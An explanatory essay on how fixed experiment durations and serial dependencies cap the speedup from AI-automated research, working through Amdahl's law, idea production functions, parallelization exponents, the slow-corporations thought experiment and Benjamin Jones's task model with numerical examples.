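# Fixed experiment times in models of AI-accelerated research

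## What an experiment's duration does to the speed of research

Models of AI-accelerated research are equations or simulations that economists and forecasters use to estimate how much faster technology would advance if AI systems did the thinking that human researchers do now. Many who build them want to know whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI does the research.

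Research involves waiting as well as thinking. A biologist waits for cells to grow, a chip designer waits for the factory, and an AI researcher waits for a training run to finish. Any model of faster research therefore contains an assumption about waiting, even if it is unstated. The thinking part is already growing quickly. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a company report that OpenAI's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026. They add that this figure measures activity, and that the report describes human steering and bottlenecks as still important.

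### Duration, throughput and serial depth

An experiment has a fixed duration if adding labour, money or computing power does not change how much calendar time it takes. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. A laboratory can raise its throughput by running more experiments in parallel, even though each one takes as long as before. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

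In each round of a hypothetical ten-round project, the researchers spend two weeks thinking (they read the last result, decide what to try and prepare it), and then an experiment runs for four weeks. Every round builds on the previous one, so the serial depth is ten and the project takes 60 weeks, of which 20 are spent thinking and 40 waiting.

If a project needs 20 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments, an AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the total from 60 weeks to 42. An AI that thinks instantly cuts it to 40. The speedup is the time research takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI for the same progress, so it is 1.43 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Going from thinking ten times faster to thinking a hundred times faster saves less than two weeks.

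Extra laboratories do not shorten this project either. Ten laboratories that each run such a project complete ten times as many experiments a week as one, but each project still takes 60 weeks.

Needing fewer rounds would also shorten the project. If the AI chose its experiments so well that five rounds achieved as much as ten, perhaps by skipping tests whose outcome it could predict, the project would take 20 weeks with instant thinking. That is a speedup of three, and the gain beyond 1.5 comes entirely from better choices. If no round depended on another, all ten experiments could start on the first day and finish in four weeks, a speedup of 15, provided the laboratory had room for ten experiments at once. With only two benches, the same ten experiments would take 20 weeks, and a third bench would reduce that time. In general, with instant thinking, the project takes at least its serial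 depth times the duration of one experiment, and at least as long as the available benches need to run all the experiments.

Real research falls somewhere between a strict chain of experiments and a set of independent tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how fast technology might advance after AI takes over research, suggests that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments by re-using existing data, and that people and later robots could run more experiments, often in parallel. Re-using data can remove the need for a round of experiments. Running experiments in parallel lets more of them finish in a given time, but it speeds up a project only where its experiments do not have to wait for each other.

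### Amdahl's law

The ceiling of 1.5 is a case of Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody speeds up caps the speedup of the whole. The name comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, who was arguing against machines built from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that "data management housekeeping" had accounted for about 40% of executed instructions for a decade, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve the share, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. If a fifth of the work stays sequential, the whole can never run more than five times faster, and Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. His paper contains no equation. The usual formula is

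S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where S is the speedup of the whole job, p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. In the ten-round project thinking takes 20 of the 60 weeks, so p is 1/3. With s = 10 the formula gives 1 / (2/3 + 1/30) = 1.43. As s grows without limit, p/s vanishes and S approaches 1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

The law assumes that the job stays the same. An AI that halves the number of rounds has changed the job, so it can reach a speedup of three without breaking the law. Much of the dispute about fast AI research is over whether AI can reduce the number of experiments needed in this way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes both positions. More thinking might substitute for more experiments, through careful design, better selection and small-scale trials, or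 ideas might eventually need large and expensive tests however much thought comes first. Measuring how long researchers wait today cannot settle the question, because it covers only the experiments that today's researchers choose to run.

### The idea production function

Amdahl's law describes one job. Models of a whole field usually start from an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the current level of technology. The economist Charles I. Jones introduced the form that most of them use in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads

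dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of a researcher, a constant that sets the scale.
- λ is the parallelization exponent. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles progress. At λ = 0.5 it multiplies progress by only 1.41. Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives duplication as the reason to expect a value below 1: people who work at the same time sometimes find the same thing.
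- β is the difficulty exponent, which measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Jones writes φ for 1 − β and lets it combine two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, but they also use up the easy ideas, as anglers use up the fish in a pond.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With β above 0, a constant number of researchers achieves ever smaller percentage gains. To keep the growth rate steady, the number of researchers must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles, which is fourfold if β is 1 and λ is 0.5. Earlier growth models had in effect set β to 0. Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that a growing population would then have made growth accelerate, which did not happen in the twentieth century. With β above 0 and λ equal to 1, growth settles at the rate of population growth divided by β, and exponential growth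 cannot continue once the population stops growing.

AI labour removes the dependence on population. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, that is, how much research work a unit of computing power does, and let C be the computing power that runs AI researchers. Ord sets L = CA, and substitution gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Hold C constant and divide by A again, and the growth rate is δ C^λ A^(λ−β). An improvement in software now does two things to the next one: it makes the next idea harder to find, through β, and it enlarges the workforce looking for that idea, through λ. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, tells which effect is stronger. If r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. That quantity and the ratio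 pass 1 together, but they are different numbers.)

Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for illustration, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 19 months, at which point A reaches infinity. Modellers call this a singularity and treat it as the point where the model has broken down. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen.

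Whether r exceeds 1 for AI software is an open empirical question. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15, and gives a median near 0.25 for the United States economy as a whole. For four other kinds of software the median estimates are above 1, but each rests on a single observed growth rate. The Stockfish estimate has the best data of the group, and it measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Its r therefore reflects the returns to running more experiments as much as the returns to thinking.

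*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this framework to a network of research sectors in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

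### Elasticity of substitution

With L = CA, research consists of thinking and nothing else. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably matter a great deal too, and that better software may not much reduce the computing power they need. In that case the simple model overstates the case for a singularity. A common repair replaces L with a mixture of cognitive labour and experiment compute, the computing power that tests research ideas as distinct from the power that runs AI researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula for such a mixture:

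F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1, where the exponents are undefined, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so F also starts at 1. The table shows F when labour grows and experiment compute stays at 1.

| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
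|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. In this example, even unlimited thinking only doubles research effort, F. Because F has a ceiling, extra AI researchers eventually stop adding anything, and the previous section's result that progress accelerates when r is above 1 no longer holds.

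The column for σ = 0.5 follows Amdahl's law, because the formula reduces there to F = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L). With γ = 2/3, K = 1 and L = 10, it gives 1.43, the same value as for the ten-round project. K means something different in the two cases, however. A company can raise the ceiling by buying more experiment compute, but it cannot buy a shorter run for an experiment of fixed duration.

### Where modellers put the waiting time

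Jones's equation has no term for the time an experiment takes. Research effort at any instant sets the rate of progress at that instant, so if effort rises tenfold on Monday, progress speeds up on Monday. The equation includes waiting only implicitly, through δ, which reflects the average pace of people who thought and waited in their usual proportions. With λ = 1, and with A roughly constant over so short a project, the equation implies that tenfold effort would cut the ten-round project from 60 weeks to six. If each round's experiment still takes four weeks, the project takes 42. How much this omission matters depends on the kind of research. According to Ord, an improvement loop in AI may take seconds (rewriting the software wrapped around a model), months (better pretraining) or decades (a successor to the lithography that prints advanced chips).

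Modellers have accounted for experiment time in four ways. The simplest is to use an exponent on research effort, λ, which Whitfill and Wu call a "parallelization penalty". A modeller can lower λ to represent waiting as well as duplication, though estimates of it vary widely. Setting λ to 0.155 makes tenfold effort yield a speedup of 1.43, which matches the ten-round project. But the same exponent gives 2.04 for a hundredfold increase, compared with 1.49 for the project, and 2.9 for a thousandfold increase. A power law has no ceiling, so an exponent that fits modest increases in effort will overstate the speedup from very large ones.

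Other modellers divide research into tasks and let AI speed up some while the rest stay slow. This applies Amdahl's law to a whole field, and it does limit the overall speedup. The limit depends on how much of the work counts as slow and on whether better thinking would reduce that amount.

A third group treats experiments as a scarce input, usually experiment compute, and combines it with labour through a formula like the one for F. This represents throughput well, since twice the compute can run twice as many training runs in parallel, but serial depth poorly. If one four-week run needs the result of another, and more machines can't speed up either, the two take eight weeks on any budget.

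The remaining option is to write the delay into the equation. Li and colleagues let the research workforce depend on the software of some time ago:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) (k A(t−D))^λ

Here c sets the scale, k converts software efficiency into labour, and D is the time an improvement takes to reach the AI systems that do the research. If D is three months, a discovery made in January adds to the workforce in April, regardless of spending. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity from this model.

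## Growth models that penalise adding researchers in parallel

Most growth models account for time spent waiting for results only through the parallelization exponent λ, which also covers duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating more people. Economists call the loss of efficiency from adding researchers "stepping on toes". At λ = 3/4, a hundred times as many researchers make research about 30 times faster. A modeller cannot tell from the exponent whether the shortfall comes from researchers repeating each other's work or waiting for results.

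The cause of the penalty matters once AI does the research. AI systems that share notes might duplicate less work than people do, which would raise λ, but sharing notes would not shorten an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

### Estimates of λ

Published estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, several of them from studies of patents. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the literature and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 15%.

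The main obstacle to a better estimate is that research effort and technology have both grown fairly steadily. Under the idea production function, when effort grows steadily, technology grows at λ/β times that rate. If effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, then λ/β must be about 0.31, but λ = 1 with β = 3.2 fits those figures as well as λ = 0.2 with β = 0.64.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had trouble separating λ from β using American data for 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations were only about as informative as three for this purpose. They estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference to progress.

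The American data came from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which sets λ to 1 in its main results. In slides on the work, Bloom and colleagues say they did this partly because there is "no consensus on the right value of λ" and partly because a different value would change only the size of the trend they found. An appendix table repeats the analysis with λ = 3/4. That value has since been used in forecasts of AI research, where the choice of λ matters much more.

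Erdil and colleagues have a firmer estimate for the chess program Stockfish. They put λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the number of tests that developers run would speed up progress by about 31%. This estimate could still be off, because developers may run more tests when they think progress is likely, and it does not correct for that.

These figures provide little evidence about adding thinkers without adding laboratories. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by wages, so an extra "researcher" in their data usually came with some equipment. A λ from such data reflects what happened when thinking and experimenting grew together.

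### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse use λ = 3/4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to estimate how far technology would advance in the decade after AI research effort catches up with human research effort. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own software. The computing power for running AI systems still doubles each year, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so research effort grows fivefold a year. Over ten years that multiplies it by about ten million. (Fivefold growth spread over the whole decade would give only about 15 years' worth of progress.)

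With β set to 2.4, λ = 3/4 and the number of researchers growing 4% a year, the model gives the familiar 1.25% yearly growth in productivity. If effort instead grows fivefold a year, productivity is about 50 times higher after a decade, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the old pace.

The equation has an exact solution, which Erdil and colleagues derive. With technology and effort both starting at 1, and δ equal to the initial growth rate of 0.0125, it is

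A(T)^β = 1 + βδ ∫ L(t)^λ dt

where the integral runs from the start to year T. Solving it this way gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of progress. Moving the equation forward in yearly steps gives 49-fold, so the published figure probably comes from a calculation of that kind. Either answer is far above a century.

The choice of λ makes a much larger difference. In every row of the table, effort grows fivefold a year, and β changes with λ so that all rows match the same past growth.

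| λ | β | Productivity after ten years | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 48 times | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 33 times | 280 |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 9 times | 175 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.1 times | 58 |

All four versions approach the same growth rate, about 65% a year, because λ/β is the same in each, but some get there sooner than others. By the end of the decade, productivity is growing that fast with λ = 0.75, but only about 22% a year with λ = 0.2. A century of progress in a decade requires a λ of roughly 0.27 or more, and the average in Sequeira and Neves's survey is below that.

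More research effort can still make up for a low λ. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, which yields about 270 years of progress in the decade even if λ is 0.2.

They have a reason to think 3/4 is too low for AI. Ekerdt and Wu, whom they cite, argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in average ability, because a growing research workforce draws in less talented people. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so λ for them might be closer to 1. This is a good argument about talent, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

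MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their simple model leaves out physical experiments, and that some experiments, such as human drug trials, have to run one after another or are hard to speed up. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average over many fields, so it could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. They caution that a simple average may mislead, because fields that advance quickly can shrink as a share of the economy. With so much research labour available, it would also be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of it to choose and design the best experiments.

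They quantify the problem in two ways. First, they allow a margin for error by raising the increase in effort needed for a century of progress from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, still far below the ten-millionfold increase in the conservative scenario. Second, they model research effort as C^0.7 P^0.3, where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending. To make research ten times faster immediately, C must rise about 80-fold if P stays fixed, compared with 21.5-fold in the model without P.

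Both methods let extra thinking make up for missing experiments if there is enough of it. The formula with P has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so it puts no ceiling on research output as thinking increases. But if a trial takes two years and the next trial needs its result, no amount of extra thinking can shorten the wait unless somebody finds a way to do without one of the trials.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention fixed lags of a few years between research effort and its results, which they say would delay the century of progress but not prevent it. That is right for a lag that occurs once, but in a chain of dependent experiments the lag recurs in every round and slows progress throughout the decade.

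### The slow corporations

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply λ to research effort as a whole. Their model therefore gives the same speedup, 50^0.75 or about 19, whether effort rises 50-fold because there are 50 times as many AI researchers or because each one thinks 50 times faster. But a researcher who thinks faster does not need to coordinate with anyone new, so there is no obvious reason to apply the same penalty to faster thinking.

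*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) presents a thought experiment centred on speed. It compares three imaginary AI companies whose chips are H100s, a processor widely used for AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
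| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading company that has hired fast | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after automating its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times faster than a person. One calendar year would seem like 50 years to them. All three companies have the same total amount of computing, so any difference in what they achieve must come from labour.

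Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. SlowCorp's slower, scarcer and worse labour therefore makes its progress at least ten times smaller. AutomatedCorp's labour improves on NormalCorp's by about as much, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. On this argument, anyone who thinks automation would barely speed up AI research should also expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

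Greenblatt and Lifland allow the penalty for adding researchers in parallel to grow with the size of the workforce. NormalCorp has five times SlowCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. If λ, the exponent applied to staff numbers, is 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, both increases multiply effective labour by about the same amount, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little above 3. Combined with the 50-fold gain in speed, the second increase makes AutomatedCorp's labour worth about 160 times NormalCorp's, before counting quality. A guess of 20 is much lower, so it already includes a large discount for the fixed supply of computing.

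In the comments on *Slow corporations*, readers questioned its argument. One expected large projects to be hard to manage, thought a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred an estimated speedup of 10 to one of 20. The reply was that such penalties apply mainly to adding workers, not to making them faster. With an exponent of 0.4, which Greenblatt described as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is worth about as much as making workers five times faster. Making them 50 times faster still counts for the full 50.

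That holds as long as the pace of research depends on how fast the researchers work. A four-week training run still takes four calendar weeks at AutomatedCorp, though the wait would feel like nearly four years to its researchers. AutomatedCorp and NormalCorp could each fit 13 such runs, one after another, into a calendar year.

Another commenter raised a version of this problem. Ten times as many chips do not make a training run ten times faster, so 500 million chips for a week are worth less than 200,000 chips for 50 years, though the total chip-time is the same. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore any advantage a company gets from having more time for its runs. The request makes sense for isolating the value of labour, but it also removes fixed durations from the comparison.

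Including fixed experiment times breaks the symmetry on which the argument depends. In the ten-round project from the previous section, people think for 20 weeks and wait 40 weeks for experiments. If they thought 50 times more slowly, the project would take 1,040 weeks instead of 60, about 17 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take 40.4 weeks, a speedup of only 1.49. A 20-fold speedup would require finishing the project in three weeks, but a single experiment takes longer than that.

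Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate the general form of this objection. They imagine aliens who do AI research 50 times more slowly than humans and could run the same thought experiment about reaching human speed. They argue that, unless we know something specific about our own position, we should not assume that the benefits of speed run out just above the human level. However, our position does differ in a specific way, because people in the ten-round project spend two thirds of their time waiting, compared with 4% for the aliens. It remains uncertain how well the example fits real AI research, since many real experiments are short and faster researchers might choose different ones.

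A third reader doubted that SlowCorp was a fair starting point. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week, and an ordinary large training run takes longer than that. A company that had developed under such limits would have adapted by spreading its training runs over far more chips and finishing them in a day. It would be less handicapped than the SlowCorp in the example, so the corresponding gain for AutomatedCorp should be smaller too.

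One commenter also argued that the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Greenblatt suggested, with low confidence, that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would mean training with about a thousand times less compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Smaller runs can also be shorter, so this approach might let a company avoid a long wait.

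Another commenter proposed modelling research as a network of steps, some of which depend on others, to see whether it is deep and narrow or wide with many ways round a slow step. Greenblatt doubted that this would add much to looking at how parallel AI research is today and what economists usually find. But the economists estimate λ, a single exponent that does not represent serial depth.

### Comparing a power law with a fixed duration

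A power law has no upper limit, so the model predicts any speedup X given X^(1/λ) times as many researchers. Finishing all ten rounds of the example project in four weeks, the time one experiment takes, would require a speedup of 15. That needs 37 times as many researchers at λ = 0.75, about 870 times as many at 0.4, and about 760,000 times as many at 0.2. Even the last figure is well within the ten-million-fold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. The project cannot take less than 40 weeks, so a lower λ only raises the number of researchers at which the model predicts an impossible speedup.

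An exponent that falls as the workforce grows is more realistic, and the slow corporations argument includes a crude version of this when it changes the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a smoother decline in a footnote. They suggest that a growing AI workforce might do the most parallelizable work first, until additional researchers have almost nothing useful to do and progress has to wait for experiments that run in series. They credit the idea to the economist Phil Trammell, who has also modelled a true ceiling.

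Their formula replaces the power of research effort with its logarithm:

g = θ ln S

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The units of S are chosen so that, at today's level, a 1% rise in effort raises g by 0.75%, as it would with λ = 3/4. If growth is 1.5% a year now, multiplying effort by ten million raises growth to 19.6% a year, or 13 times the current rate. Under the power law, the same increase in effort would multiply the growth rate by about 178,000.

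MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this formula the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially once new ideas also become harder to find. The case is weaker still because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, the ten years add up to about 70 years of progress at the old pace. The logarithm still has no upper limit, since each further tenfold increase in researchers adds 2.6 percentage points to annual growth.

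## Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks AI cannot speed up

A model has a true ceiling on how much AI can speed up research if it divides research into tasks and lets AI speed up only some of them. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) develops such a model in detail. He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones whose 1995 version of the idea production function most of these models use.

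The model calculates how much progress a laboratory makes with a given research budget. The laboratory's work consists of many tasks, such as framing a question, writing code, running a test and analysing the result. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Machines here include microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. The laboratory uses a machine wherever that is cheaper, and it divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

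### Three parameters and a limit

Everything then depends on three quantities:

- the share of research tasks that machines perform
- how productive machines are at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how far a task that goes slowly holds back the rest.

Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which is below zero throughout the paper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 1/(1−θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5.

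Together these determine a figure that is easier to observe, the share of research spending that goes to machines. If machines do half the tasks, at a quarter of what people would cost, and σ is 0.5, they take a third of the budget. Call this share p, and suppose machines become s times as productive at the tasks they already do. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

S = (1 − p + p s^(−(1−σ)))^(−1/(1−σ))

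As s goes to infinity, S approaches (1 − p)^(−1/(1−σ)). With p = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, machines that are ten times as productive speed up research by a factor of 1.68. The factor rises to 2.04 for machines that are a hundred times as productive and 2.25 for infinitely productive ones. Jones points out that even 2.25 is generous, because much of the non-labour budget pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.44.

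AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If it takes over a fraction q of these tasks and does them infinitely well, the limit becomes ((1−q)(1−p))^(−1/(1−σ)). The table shows this limit, assuming machines initially account for a third of spending.

| Share of present human tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
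| 50% | 3 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 48 | 225 |

When σ = 0, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with shares of spending instead of shares of time.

AI speeds up research much more by taking over more tasks than by doing a few of them extremely well. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it raises the rate of progress tenfold. With σ = 0.5, AI must take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do to reach that threshold, however productive it is. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about a hundred times as productive, while at 80% about ten times is enough. With σ = 0.3, the minimum share rises to 70%. These figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Where ideas get harder to find as a field advances, part of the gain fades later.

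The evidence for σ = 0.5 is indirect. It comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median θ of about −1. That estimate is based on differences between the people on research teams, not on cases where thinking became abundant and experiments did not.

Jones also notes that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not sped up to match. This is a good reason to think σ is below 1, but it hardly helps to estimate how far below. If such calculations had taken 10% of research spending, making them free would have sped up economics by 23% at σ = 0.5 and by 16% at σ = 0.3, and nobody measures progress in economics finely enough to tell the two apart.

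### Cancer drugs and software

The formula is the same for every field, but the share of tasks that AI can take over varies. In pure mathematics and software design, thinking accounts for nearly all the work, so Jones expects a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, the gain might be modest.

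Someone developing a cancer drug has to identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein looks like and does, find a compound that disrupts it without too many side effects, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, deals with one early step. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) called AlphaFold a huge achievement but said it would not make cancer drug discovery ten times faster, because so many of the later steps are experimental. He predicted that AI would have the biggest effects in fields such as algorithm design, where researchers can do everything on a computer.

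These are judgements about the mix of tasks, and Jones has not estimated the three parameters for either field. He suggests that AI benchmarks could be used to estimate them. One candidate is PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system managed 21% of them when the benchmark appeared in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

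The contrast between laboratory and computer works less well for AI research itself, because a training run happens entirely on a computer and can still take weeks.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of that input. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed thinking about intelligence in the same way. He wanted to know which other factors hold progress back once intelligence is plentiful.

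In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in machines raises the rate of progress by p%, where p is machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so p is at most about 1/3. This effect shrinks as machines improve, because a laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on tasks that have become cheap.

Amodei also asked "on what timescale" being smarter helps with a task, and the first limit in the essay's list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The share of spending on machines doesn't measure how long experiments take or how many must be done in sequence.

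Amodei is nevertheless far more optimistic about biology than the 1/3 would suggest. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing data, which in the task model means taking over most of what people do. He also argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to put it to use, a delay that seems due more to a shortage of insight than of experiments. Amodei adds that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

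If that is right, fixed experiment times would delay each discovery without much reducing the number made per decade. The argument is weaker for turning a discovery into a treatment, because those tests must be done one after another.

### A slow task and a fixed wait

In Jones's model, spending more on slow tasks speeds them up. When AI makes some tasks nearly free, the laboratory spends the savings on the remaining tasks, which raises the rate of progress in the formula. In practice, the savings can pay for more experiments, but a four-week experiment still takes four weeks.

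Moving money to the tasks AI cannot speed up accounts for a large part of the predicted gain. In the San Francisco talk, Jones imagined making half of all research tasks infinitely productive and leaving the rest unchanged. The speedup was 2, the harmonic mean of one and infinity. The formula in the 2025 paper gives 4 for the same case, with p and σ both 0.5, because the freed half of the budget doubles the effort on the other tasks. In general, moving the money multiplies the limit on the speedup by 1/(1−p).

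Each round of the ten-round project from the earlier sections has two weeks of thinking and a four-week experiment. If thinking takes a third of the budget as well as a third of the time, the formula with instant thinking and σ = 0.5 gives a speedup of 2.25. That would finish the 60-week project in under 27 weeks, but ten four-week experiments in a row take 40. The formula multiplies a factor of 1.5 from instant thinking by another 1.5 from spending 1.5 times as much on experiments, and the extra spending doesn't shorten this project.

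If no money is moved, every figure in the σ = 0.5 column of the table falls to the corresponding figure in the σ = 0 column. The gap is widest where AI takes over most of the work. For example, suppose people and machines can speed up everything in a 60-week project except one four-week experiment. The experiment takes 1/15 of the project's time. If it also accounts for 1/15 of the cost, the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a speedup of 225, which would finish the project in less than two days. The true limit is a speedup of 15, because the experiment still takes four weeks.

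The extra experiments still have some value. A laboratory that screens unrelated compounds gets 1.5 times as many results a month, and the formula's logic holds in that case. In a chain of experiments, the laboratory can test several versions of each round's experiment side by side, and with better information it might need one fewer round later. How often that happens depends on the field, and σ was not estimated from data on such savings in rounds.

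Measuring the slow part by its cost is also a problem because waiting can be cheap. Cells in an incubator use only some electricity and a shelf. If waiting takes two thirds of a project's time but only 5% of its budget, the formula gives a limit of 400 with σ = 0.5, and 20 even with σ = 0. The limit for a strict chain is 1.5. A modeller would have to use shares of calendar time instead of spending, and set σ to 0, to represent such a chain.

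*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI research that feeds back into itself, instead treats duration as a separate limit. When research throughput is high, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the feedback can build up.

A modeller using the task model can also err in the other direction by treating today's experiments as permanent. Amodei suggests that AI might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. That would remove the wait for those animal experiments.

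### Automating the tasks that remain

The ceilings in the table hold only while the list of human tasks stays the same. Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation moves through the remaining tasks fast enough. Their condition is that two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

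In a simplified version of the model with one sector, the loops together reduce the share of research that AI must do for progress to accelerate. The earlier condition for acceleration was that the returns to research, r, exceed 1. If AI does a fraction f of the research and σ is 1, the condition becomes f × r > 1. With r = 1.39, AI has to do at least 72% of the work. If the economic loop also raises computing power by 41% each time software efficiency doubles, because a richer economy can pay for it, the required share falls to 48%.

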